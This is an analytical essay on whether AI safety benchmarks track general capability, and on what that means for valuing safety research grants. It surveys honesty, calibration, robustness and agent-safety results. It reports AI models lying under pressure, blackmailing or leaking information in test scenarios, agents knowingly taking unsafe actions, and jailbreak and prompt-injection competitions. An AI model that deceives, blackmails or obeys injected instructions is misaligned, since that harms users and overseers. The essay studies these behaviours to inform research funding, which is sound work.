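The test needs results, so nobody can yet calculate the gain from a new grant such as Rochester's. Until then, an analyst can only guess from similar projects or leave the grant's status open. Failed projects are also a problem, because a well-designed attempt at robustness has a gain of zero if it doesn't work. If such attempts counted for nothing, the total would measure researchers' luck as well as the funder's effort.

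The benchmark test doesn't work for theory, even after the research is finished. If NSF's award for calibrated hypothesis testing leads to a proof that a procedure controls false discoveries, there will be no model to score before and after. Someone may use the proof to build a safer system ten years later, but by then it will be hard to say how much of the improvement came from the theorem.

Hendrycks and Mazeika would not dismiss such work. They call it simplistic to require all research to show that it reduces risk directly, because safety also depends on indirect factors such as good monitoring tools and an organisation's attitudes. They value research that identifies dead ends, and note that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and encourage many people to work on them. DARPA's benchmark award to the University of Maryland would produce no gain at fixed capability, because a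 benchmark doesn't improve any model. But without robustness benchmarks, nobody could measure such gains from other people's methods.

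## Whether the 2024 correlations hold for newer models

Discounting research because it correlates with general capabilities makes sense only if the correlations last at least as long as the grants. adamk and colleagues warned that their correlations might not last, citing TruthfulQA as an example and sycophancy as a likely next one.

TruthfulQA scores fell at first as models grew, because larger models repeated more common misconceptions. The trend reversed as models grew larger still, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues recount in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). By 2024 the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general capabilities was 81 percent among chat models. A funder who discounted grants according to this correlation would have valued truthfulness grants in full when the test was new and marked down the same grants a few years later.

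ANLI, a set of language puzzles, may have a similar history. Its creators kept examples that fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI and its counterpart for images, ImageNet-A, may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but by 2024 scores on both were nearly indistinguishable from general performance. This is probably because newer models don't have the particular weaknesses the examples exploited, so the examples are now difficult only in ordinary ways. The 2024 paper advises developers to reassess such correlations regularly as training methods change.

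Nobody appears to have repeated the whole 2024 analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses that analysis as a template, but for auditing how academic papers report what AI can do. The closest work to a repetition covers only tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over several steps. The rest of the newer evidence comes from separate studies that each measure safety and capability differently.

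### Whether one capabilities score still works

The 2024 method assumes that one number can summarise a model's general capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 68 percent between capability benchmarks of different kinds and 79 percent between benchmarks of the same kind. The 2024 average among chat models was 67.5 percent, so using a single score still looks reasonable.

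Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also uses a principal component analysis like the one behind the 2024 capabilities score. It reports one large component and a much smaller one that is borderline significant. Models that score high on the smaller component tend to be good at acting as agents but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. If this pattern is real, a safety test for agents could track how skilled a model is as an agent and still look unrelated to capability, only because the capabilities score relies on exam questions.

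Epoch AI adds that correlations are higher when benchmarks span many years and few models have been tested on both, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The commenter shash42 raised a similar worry about the 2024 safety correlations.

### Accuracy and honesty

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It is the kind of separate honesty benchmark that the 2024 team asked for. It isn't an independent check, because Richard Ren is the first author of both the MASK paper and the 2024 paper.

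Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a factual claim with a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie about it, such as a role in which the truth would be inconvenient. The researchers also ask about the fact three times neutrally, and add two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is false. Another language model classifies the answers. The automated result matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4 percent of 150 examples they labelled by hand.

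Across 27 models from five families, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (rank correlation 87.3 percent), while honesty tended to fall (−59.9 percent). The approximation used earlier for the 2024 figures gives 95 percent intervals of 74 to 94 percent for accuracy and −80 to −28 percent for honesty. Honesty also differed between leading models: Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 percent.

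The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty. A model without a consistent belief can't lie under the paper's definition, and the MASK team find that larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief in 50 of 100 examples and a large one in 90, and each lies in 40 percent of those cases. The small model tells 20 lies and the large one 36, so their honesty scores are 80 and 64 even though they are equally willing to lie. It is safer to conclude that honesty didn't improve with scale than that scale made models less honest.

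Simple methods improved honesty on the same model. Adding an instruction to be truthful raised honesty by 12.2 percent for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 percent for Llama-2-13B. Both models still lied often, but honesty research can evidently produce improvements that larger models don't.

A model can also mislead people without lying, by guessing when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested this on 36 models with 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define

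hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined answers)

The denominator includes every question the model did not answer correctly, and the instructions tell models that declining is better than being wrong. A model that answers few questions correctly therefore has a low rate if it declines most of the others.

Accuracy rose with model size among the models with published sizes, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39 percent accuracy and an 81 percent hallucination rate, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16 percent accuracy and a 26 percent hallucination rate, or about 22 wrong answers per 100. Jackson and colleagues report this relationship through charts and examples instead of a correlation coefficient, so its strength isn't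 directly comparable with the 2024 figures.

This complicates the 2024 conclusion that hallucinations generally decrease as capability rises. If a model guesses on 60 percent of the questions it can't answer and its accuracy rises from 20 to 40 percent, its wrong answers fall from 48 to 36 per 100 questions. Users see fewer false statements, but the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. Larger models may keep making fewer errors overall, but that ability hasn't improved reliably. Research on making models abstain addresses this problem, and NSF's San Diego grant partly funds such work.

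### Calibration on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. Scale AI, which helps run it, asks models how confident they are in each answer and computes the root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gap between that confidence and accuracy. In the 2024 data, low error on a similar measure correlated only 20 percent with accuracy among chat models.

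The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results for eight models as of 18 February 2026. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and error. If a model were equally overconfident about every answer, that sum would equal its stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
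| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and low calibration error is 81 percent. Most of this apparently complete change from 2024 could be arithmetic. If a model's stated confidence is always 90 percent, its calibration error is 85 points when it gets 5 percent of answers right and 45 points when it gets 45 percent right, even though its confidence is the same in both cases.

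The sums support this reading. They range from 80 to 96 percent and have a correlation of only about 10 percent with accuracy, so the more accurate models don't seem noticeably less confident. This is a rough check, because uneven overconfidence raises the error, which makes the sum an upper limit on average confidence.

Eight models are also too few to establish much. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions might be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to one of these questions is marked wrong and looks miscalibrated, and this should happen more often to the best models.

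Accuracy has continued to rise. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5 percent. Calibration error on this exam will probably fall as accuracy rises, even if models get no better at judging their own answers. To test whether this judgment has improved, researchers would need to compare models on questions where they have similar accuracy.

### Resistance to attack

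In 2024, more capable chat models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The correlations ranged from −28 to −43 percent. In two large public competitions since then, people have tried to make AI agents break their rules.

The larger one ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, and over 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then used the successful attempts to build a benchmark and ran it on 19 models.

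The organisers used GPQA scores to measure capability. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but the organisers concluded that there was little or no consistent relationship. They point out that o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capability but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

These pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, since even a correlation of 60 percent allows many exceptions. The organisers call the overall correlation non-negligible. More capable models seem to do modestly better, but not by enough to solve the problem, since every model in the competition failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested.

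*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition involving 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness. With 13 models, though, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95 percent interval of about −55 to 55 percent. Participants also chose which anonymised models to attack, so the models didn't face identical tests. Some co-authors work for companies whose models were tested.

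The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models is more informative. Both models are highly capable, so something other than general capability must explain much of the gap. Robustness research is one possible explanation.

Dziemian and colleagues also warn that fixed security benchmarks quickly go out of date as attackers adapt. These benchmarks could eventually follow the same path as ANLI. Newer models would do better on a fixed list of old attacks, and the correlation with capability would rise, while new attacks still succeeded. An analyst who discounted robustness grants because of that correlation would be relying on an obsolete test.

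### Judging danger and causing it

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the 2024 analysis. It runs four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, including closed models. Its capability measure combines two exam-style tests, GPQA and MMLU, so it covers knowledge but not skill at using tools.

One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read 571 records of agents at work and decide which are unsafe. Among 20 models, the correlation with MMLU depended heavily on the scoring method:

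- 76 percent for F1, the benchmark's main score, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right
- 71 percent for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records
- 16 percent for specificity, the share of safe records a model correctly calls safe

The main score is a poor guide even before one considers capability. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that calls everything unsafe gets

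F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, that is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that produced usable answers. The same program has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, so balanced accuracy is more trustworthy evidence that capable models are better at recognising danger.

Tests of agents' behavior gave weaker correlations. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out on request, and InjecAgent measures whether it follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The published scores for 18 models imply rank correlations with GPQA of about 12 percent for safety on AgentHarm and 29 percent for safety on InjecAgent. Both are low by the 2024 standard, but with so few models, the interval around the InjecAgent figure runs from about −20 to 67 percent.

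AgentHarm seems to measure a real property. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 72 percent between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. Some models are consistently less willing to help with harm than others, and capability doesn't explain the difference. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation doesn't show that either one measures safety in general.

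Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, avoiding this behavior had a correlation of −44 percent with capability, which suggested that more capable models behaved worse. The correlation was 7 percent among 19 models added later and −16 percent across all 40. The interval for the combined figure is about −45 to 16 percent, so there is no clear trend.

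The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and MMLU fell from 85 percent for the first nine models to 16 percent for 20. The usual confidence interval for the first figure runs from 43 to 97 percent, which excludes the second. That interval was badly misleading because its formula assumes that models are independent draws. If the two figures had been published a year apart, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for a change in AI.

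*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that several found preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In several, agents also recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. That fits the 2024 contrast between ETHICS and the sycophancy test, but the blackmail results show why preliminary findings from a few models need to be replicated.

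### Which classifications would change

The newer findings fall into three groups, although the evidence for some of them is thin.

| As capability rises | Property | Newer result | 2024 result for chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Factual accuracy | 87% with training compute, 27 models | 81% on TruthfulQA |
| Improves | Recognising unsafe agent behaviour | 71% with MMLU, 20 models | Not tested |
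| Improves, perhaps only through accuracy | Calibration | 81% with accuracy, 8 models | 20% with accuracy |
| No consistent change | Declining to guess | No coefficient, 36 models | Not tested separately |
| No consistent change | Resisting attacks | Weak improvement, 19 and 13 models | −28% to −43% |
| No consistent change | Refusing harmful agent tasks | 12% with GPQA, 18 models | Not tested |
| No consistent change | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −16%, 40 models | Not tested |
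| Worsens, perhaps partly because of scoring | Honesty under pressure | −60% with training compute, 27 models | Not tested separately |

The 2024 analysis largely classed truthfulness and hallucination as properties that improve with capability, and this is the conclusion that most clearly needs revising. Accuracy still improves with capability, but honesty and willingness to admit ignorance don't. Discounting all "truthfulness research" would therefore penalise work on those two properties, which larger models seem least likely to replace. Hendrycks and Mazeika separated honesty from accuracy on conceptual grounds in 2022, and data now support the distinction.

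Resistance to attack would still be classified as having a low correlation with general capabilities, but one can no longer assume that more capable models are more vulnerable. Calibration should also keep its 2024 classification until someone compares models on questions of suitable difficulty. The newer results give no reason to reclassify bias or knowledge useful for weapons, because none of them repeats the 2024 tests in those areas.

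The samples also omit the newest systems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI calls the model the most intelligent in the world and the one best aligned with human intentions. Since scores on the 2024 alignment benchmarks correlated closely with capability, both claims could describe the same improvement. OpenAI also claims leading performance in cybersecurity, which fits the 2024 finding that knowledge useful for cyberattacks grows with capability. But a company's description of one model can't establish a correlation. That would require comparing Astra's safety with that of other models on the same tests.

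The prediction about sycophancy is also unresolved. MASK pressures models to say false things, but it doesn't repeat the 2024 test of whether they echo a user's preferred answer. If the correlation, which was −67 percent in 2024, rises as TruthfulQA's did, sycophancy research could eventually qualify for a discount. Until someone measures that rise, an analyst has no basis for applying the discount to current grants.

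## Robustness research that raised accuracy

Robustness was usually the largest category of trustworthy-AI research in FAS's sample of NSF grants, so how an analyst treats it strongly affects the total. A single discount makes less sense for robustness than for any other category, because in the 2024 data the correlations between robustness tests and general capabilities range from almost perfect to clearly negative.

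| Test | What the model has to cope with | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that fooled an earlier network | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language puzzles that fooled earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes tuned to fool chat models | 45.8% |
| GCG | Computer-generated strings of text that get harmful requests past safeguards | −28.4% |
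| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote for the same purpose | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Tiny pixel changes calculated to cause a mistake | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

For the two image tests, Ren and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. The other six tests use only the 26 chat models, so the correlations near the cut-off are imprecise. By the approximation used earlier, the 95 percent interval for AdvGLUE++ runs from about 9 to 72 percent. Of the three jailbreak tests, only TAP has an interval entirely below zero.

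AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ take their questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test. Scores on the unaltered questions already have a 61.7 percent correlation with capabilities, so adding attacks didn't do much to separate robustness from general skill.

ImageNet-A tracks capability because its creators collected labelled photographs from the web and kept only those that a network called ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 image models on this and many other tests. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored barely above the 0.5 percent they would get by guessing on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The correlation between the two scores is also high, and better general vision accounts for most of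 the progress on ImageNet-A.

Ren and colleagues calculated the PGD figure on a different set of networks from the ones they used for ImageNet-A. PGD (projected gradient descent) repeatedly makes the small change to each pixel that would most increase a model's error, staying within a fixed limit. Here, each colour value could move by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Nearly all of the PGD networks had trained on attacked images. Of the 64 networks, 52 are versions of four designs, and these versions differ mostly in the strength of that training. Stronger training of this kind usually lowers ordinary accuracy and improves resistance to attack, which by itself pushes the correlation below zero. The −41.8 percent figure probably reflects this trade-off more than any tendency for image models to become easier to attack as they improve.

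### Accuracy beyond the trend

Taori and colleagues proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is the gain at fixed capability with ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability. If acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy under changed conditions, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where β gives the accuracy one would expect under changed conditions from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy.

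In their example, model A scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 percent under changed conditions, while model B scores 90 and 76. Model B is more accurate under changed conditions, but its score drops by 14 points, while model A's drops by only 5. If ordinary models that score 80 on the standard test get 68 under changed conditions, and those that score 90 get 79, model A has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and model B has 76 − 79 = −3.

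To estimate β, Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained without any special attention to robustness. They drew a straight line through the models' scores after converting each accuracy x to

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

This rescaling stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. In the linear fit, standard accuracy explained practically all of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

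Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong relationships between standard accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions in other kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationships held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, but were weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of medical tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend, so that accuracy under changed conditions falls as standard accuracy rises. An analyst assessing a grant for hospital software would need to check the trend on hospital data.

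Of the 204 models, 86 used an explicit robustness method, and most of those methods gave little or no improvement on new photographs beyond what accuracy predicted. Doing unusually well on artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with doing unusually well on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and doing well under adversarial attack had almost no correlation with it (−0.05). Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, but not all.

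Taori and colleagues worried that people might use these results as a reason to stop research on attacks and corruptions. They said they didn't intend this, because attacks are a security problem whether or not resisting them improves accuracy on new photographs. A funder should likewise judge a security grant by how well it helps models resist attacks.

A method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse overall, so Taori and colleagues also used relative robustness, which is how much the method raises or lowers a model's accuracy under changed conditions. A useful method should improve both measures.

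### Noisy Student training

Two methods from 2019 raised ordinary accuracy and robustness together. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, described the first, which works as follows:

1. Train a "teacher" network on labelled photographs.
2. Have the teacher label a huge collection of unlabelled photographs.
3. Train a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both collections, while distorting its images and randomly switching off parts of the network.
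4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels clean images, but the student has to predict those labels from distorted versions. Copying the teacher isn't enough to do this, so the student learns to ignore the distortions. The team used about 300 million unlabelled images and ran three rounds with their largest network, EfficientNet-L2.

The fairest way to see what the training did is to compare EfficientNet-L2 with and without it:

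| Measure | Ordinary training | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| Accuracy under a strong PGD attack | 1.1% | 4.4% |

The gain of 34 points on ImageNet-A looks spectacular, but most of it is what the trend would lead one to expect. At 8 points or more per point of ImageNet accuracy, a rise of 2.9 points predicts at least 23 of the 34. (This is rough, because Taori and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on only the 200 kinds of object that appear in ImageNet-A.)

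On ImageNetV2 the excess was much smaller. The Noisy Student network lost 7.5 points on the new photographs, while a typical model with the same accuracy would lose 8.6, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. It beat the trend by more, 2.4 and 7.4 points, on two video tests that count a model as wrong if it misclassifies any of several nearly identical frames.

The extra images probably don't account for all of this. Taori and colleagues also tested an older network trained on the same 300 million images, and it scored 0.23 points below the ImageNetV2 trend.

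Xie and colleagues called the robustness gains surprising because they hadn't optimised the method for robustness. Their training distortions overlapped slightly with the test corruptions, for example in changes to brightness, which may have helped. Under the strong attack, the network was still wrong more than 95 percent of the time.

An analyst who classified research by its stated aim would call this work capabilities research and leave it out of the safety total, even though it improved corruption robustness more than many projects meant to do so.

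### What adversarial training costs

The usual defence against attacks such as PGD is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average error L over images x with labels y:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst change ε that the attacker can make within the limit:

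minimise over θ: average of [max over ε of L(θ, x + ε, y)]

This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, sometimes by a great deal. Taori and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show how much:

| Version of ResNet-50 | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Mild attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1% | 41.6% | 21.2% |
| Trained against changes of up to 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | about 60% |
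| Trained against changes of up to 8/255 | 47.9% | 23.9% | 47.0% |

The weaker defence lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 14 points and nearly tripled accuracy under attack. The stronger defence was less accurate than the weaker one even under these attacks, which were so mild that its extra protection did not make up for its further loss of general accuracy. Both defences also reduced another kind of robustness, the ability to recognise corrupted images.

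Video tests show why Taori and colleagues wanted both of their measures. On one test, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their lower standard accuracy would predict. But the ResNet-50 versions were still on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ResNet-50 without adversarial training.

### AdvProp

The second method, AdvProp, turns adversarial training into a way to raise ordinary accuracy. It comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. (This is Cihang Xie, whereas the first author of the Noisy Student paper is Qizhe Xie.)

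Their explanation for the usual loss of accuracy involves batch normalisation, a step in which a network rescales its internal signals using the average and spread of the images it is currently processing. Attacked images produce a different average and spread from clean ones. If a network processes both together, the shared figures are wrong for each. AdvProp keeps two sets of figures, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares almost everything else. In each training step, it does the following:

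1. Take a batch of clean images and create an attacked copy of it.
2. Run each batch through the network with its own normalisation figures.
3. Add the two errors and adjust the network to reduce the total.

After training, the developer discards the figures for attacked images and uses the network normally.

Four ResNets of different sizes lost between 1.4 and 3.2 points of ImageNet accuracy under conventional adversarial training, which mixed clean and attacked images. With AdvProp, the same designs gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points. AdvProp also raised the accuracy of a larger network, EfficientNet-B7, from 84.5 to 85.2 percent on ImageNet and from 37.7 to 44.7 percent on ImageNet-A, and it lowered the network's mean corruption error from 59.4 to 52.9. Based on the trend, at least 5.6 of those 7 points on ImageNet-A would be expected from the higher ImageNet accuracy alone.

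The smaller EfficientNet-B3 is a better test of what AdvProp contributes, because its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. These are the results that Taori and colleagues got for it and for the larger B6:

| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Mild attacks | Excess over ImageNetV2 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 81.05% | 55.5% | 31.8% | 0.17 points |
| B3 with AdvProp | 81.09% | 60.6% | 51.1% | 0.29 points |
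| B6 | 84.13% | 63.4% | 34.3% | 0.14 points |
| B6 with AdvProp | 84.76% | 68.7% | 50.7% | 0.75 points |

With AdvProp, B3 gained 0.04 points on ordinary images, 5.1 on corrupted images and 19.3 under attack. Higher general accuracy can't explain the last two gains. But AdvProp added little on new photographs. It raised B6's margin over the ImageNetV2 trend by 0.6 points but slightly reduced the margins of the smaller B1 and B2, so the effect may be partly chance. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, an AdvProp network beat the trend by 7.5 points. AdvProp therefore counts as a large or a negligible advance in robustness depending on which changes in conditions one cares about.

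AdvProp didn't make networks as resistant to attacks as a dedicated defence would. The ResNet-50 with the weaker defence got about 60 percent right under the mild attacks, compared with 51 percent for B3 with AdvProp, although B3 is a much better network in general. A bank checking identity documents might accept lower accuracy in return for that resistance, but most users wouldn't.

Conventional adversarial training can also raise accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that training on a mixture of clean and attacked images raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, almost as much as AdvProp did. They attributed the gain to using a stronger network and weaker attacks than earlier researchers had. The same method didn't raise accuracy for ResNets, even the largest one they tried, so network design seems to matter too.

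With AdvProp, a still larger EfficientNet reached 85.5 percent on ImageNet, the best result at the time for a network trained without extra data. Hendrycks said safety researchers should leave adversarial robustness to others if it had become the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, and this result comes close to meeting that condition. But the techniques that raised accuracy didn't give the strongest defence, and Noisy Student training, published in the same month, did better on ImageNet while barely helping against strong attacks. Capabilities researchers had a reason to adopt AdvProp but no similar reason to work on defences that lowered accuracy by 14 points.

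The US Office of Naval Research partly supported two of the AdvProp researchers, so some of the project's funding was public. The paper's main stated goal is to recognize clean images better. An analyst who classified the work by that goal would count none of the Navy's money as safety spending, but one who classified it by B3's results at nearly constant accuracy would count at least some of it.

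### From image networks to language models

These gains and losses all come from image networks from 2019 and 2020, and they may not carry over to language models. An attack on an image network makes it misclassify something, whereas a jailbreak makes a chat model do something it would normally refuse. Training against jailbreaks could leave exam scores unchanged and still make the model less useful, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An analyst who looked only at a capabilities score would miss that loss of usefulness.

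The 2025 agent competition, in which capability and robustness were only loosely related, doesn't settle the matter. It compared finished models from different developers, which differ in far more than their robustness training. It would help to have the comparison available for B3, which tests the same model, with and without the training, on general tasks, harmless requests and new attacks.

### Where a correlation rule works

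A rule that discounts grants when their benchmark correlates strongly with capabilities works reasonably well for ImageNet-A, and probably for ANLI. Both consist of fixed examples that fooled earlier models. Taori and colleagues describe a similar language test, SWAG, whose creators had also filtered out examples that existing models found easy. The best model scored 59 percent when the test came out. Two months later BERT, a new general-purpose model, scored 86 percent, slightly above a human expert. A grant to improve scores on such a test would have added very little to the progress that was about to happen anyway.

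The rule also gives a sensible answer for jailbreaks, where the 2024 figures offer no sign that capability alone brings resistance.

The rule of discounting research on properties that correlate with general capabilities fails for corruption robustness. Without AdvProp, EfficientNets B3, B4, B5 and B6 had accuracies of 55.5, 59.6, 62.3 and 63.4 percent on corrupted images, a rank correlation of 100 percent with their accuracies on ordinary images. Someone applying the rule would therefore discount AdvProp heavily. Yet AdvProp raised B3's accuracy on corrupted images to 60.6 percent, above that of the larger B4 without AdvProp, with practically no increase in accuracy on ordinary images.

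For adversarial training, the rule errs in the other direction. Because the correlation for PGD is negative, every grant for adversarial training would get full credit, including one that produced the ResNet-50 with the weaker defence. That network is safer where someone is likely to tamper with its images. In a delivery robot that often operates in fog and is rarely attacked, it would probably be more dangerous than the undefended version, because its accuracy on corrupted images is 9 points lower.

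## Calibration research and its effect on accuracy

Ren and colleagues (2024) found that calibration correlated with accuracy either almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on which of two error measures they used. They applied both measures to the same kinds of models and questions, so the difference comes from the formulas.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what happened. If c is the model's confidence in the answer it chose, and y is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

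Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. An answer with 80 percent confidence adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. (Ren and colleagues' version also includes the probabilities of the answers the model didn't choose.)

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. If a(c) is the share of right answers among those with confidence c, then

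RMS calibration error = √(average of (a(c) − c)²)

The two measures are related, because the Brier score is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it is small for a highly accurate model, which is nearly always right.

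Model C, a hypothetical model, is 90 percent confident on half the questions and 30 percent confident on the other half. Its accuracy on each half exactly matches its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | RMS calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | Always 99% | 9 points | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
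| C | 60% | 90% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model B has the best Brier score even though it is the only miscalibrated model of the three. Its higher accuracy lowers the refinement term by far more than its overconfidence raises the calibration term.

RMS calibration error has a different weakness, since it gives A and C the same perfect score. People using C could check its low-confidence answers and rely on the rest, but A's confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. AUROC, used earlier for anomaly detectors, reflects this difference. Here it is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 50 percent for A and 81 percent for C.

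These are the correlations with accuracy that Ren and colleagues found, with the signs set so that a positive figure means more accurate models are better calibrated:

| Measure | Chat models | Base models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The results were similar on other sets of questions. The low figures are imprecise. For 26 chat models, the approximation used earlier gives a 95 percent interval of about −20 to 55 percent around the 20.1 percent figure, so a moderate relationship is possible.

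An analyst who used the Brier score would discount calibration grants as if they funded accuracy research, while one who used RMS calibration error would count them in full. Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error, and they are right for comparisons between models. An analyst would also want AUROC for research on abstaining.

Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A base model is trained to assign probabilities to text and is penalized when it gives the real text a low probability. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove that kind of error. Later training by reinforcement learning optimizes for other goals. The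 paper, most of whose authors work at OpenAI, reprints the company's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This counts against the idea that calibration will improve by itself, because the training that makes a model useful to customers seems to make calibration worse.

### Temperature scaling

Calibration also declined in image networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer ResNet. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but much too confident. Making ResNets deeper or wider reduced classification error but substantially increased calibration error.

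"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests why a network's probabilities can get worse as its accuracy improves, though it doesn't claim to have shown the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the network's probabilities were getting worse. A funder reading these results in 2017 would have had no reason to expect larger networks to solve the problem.

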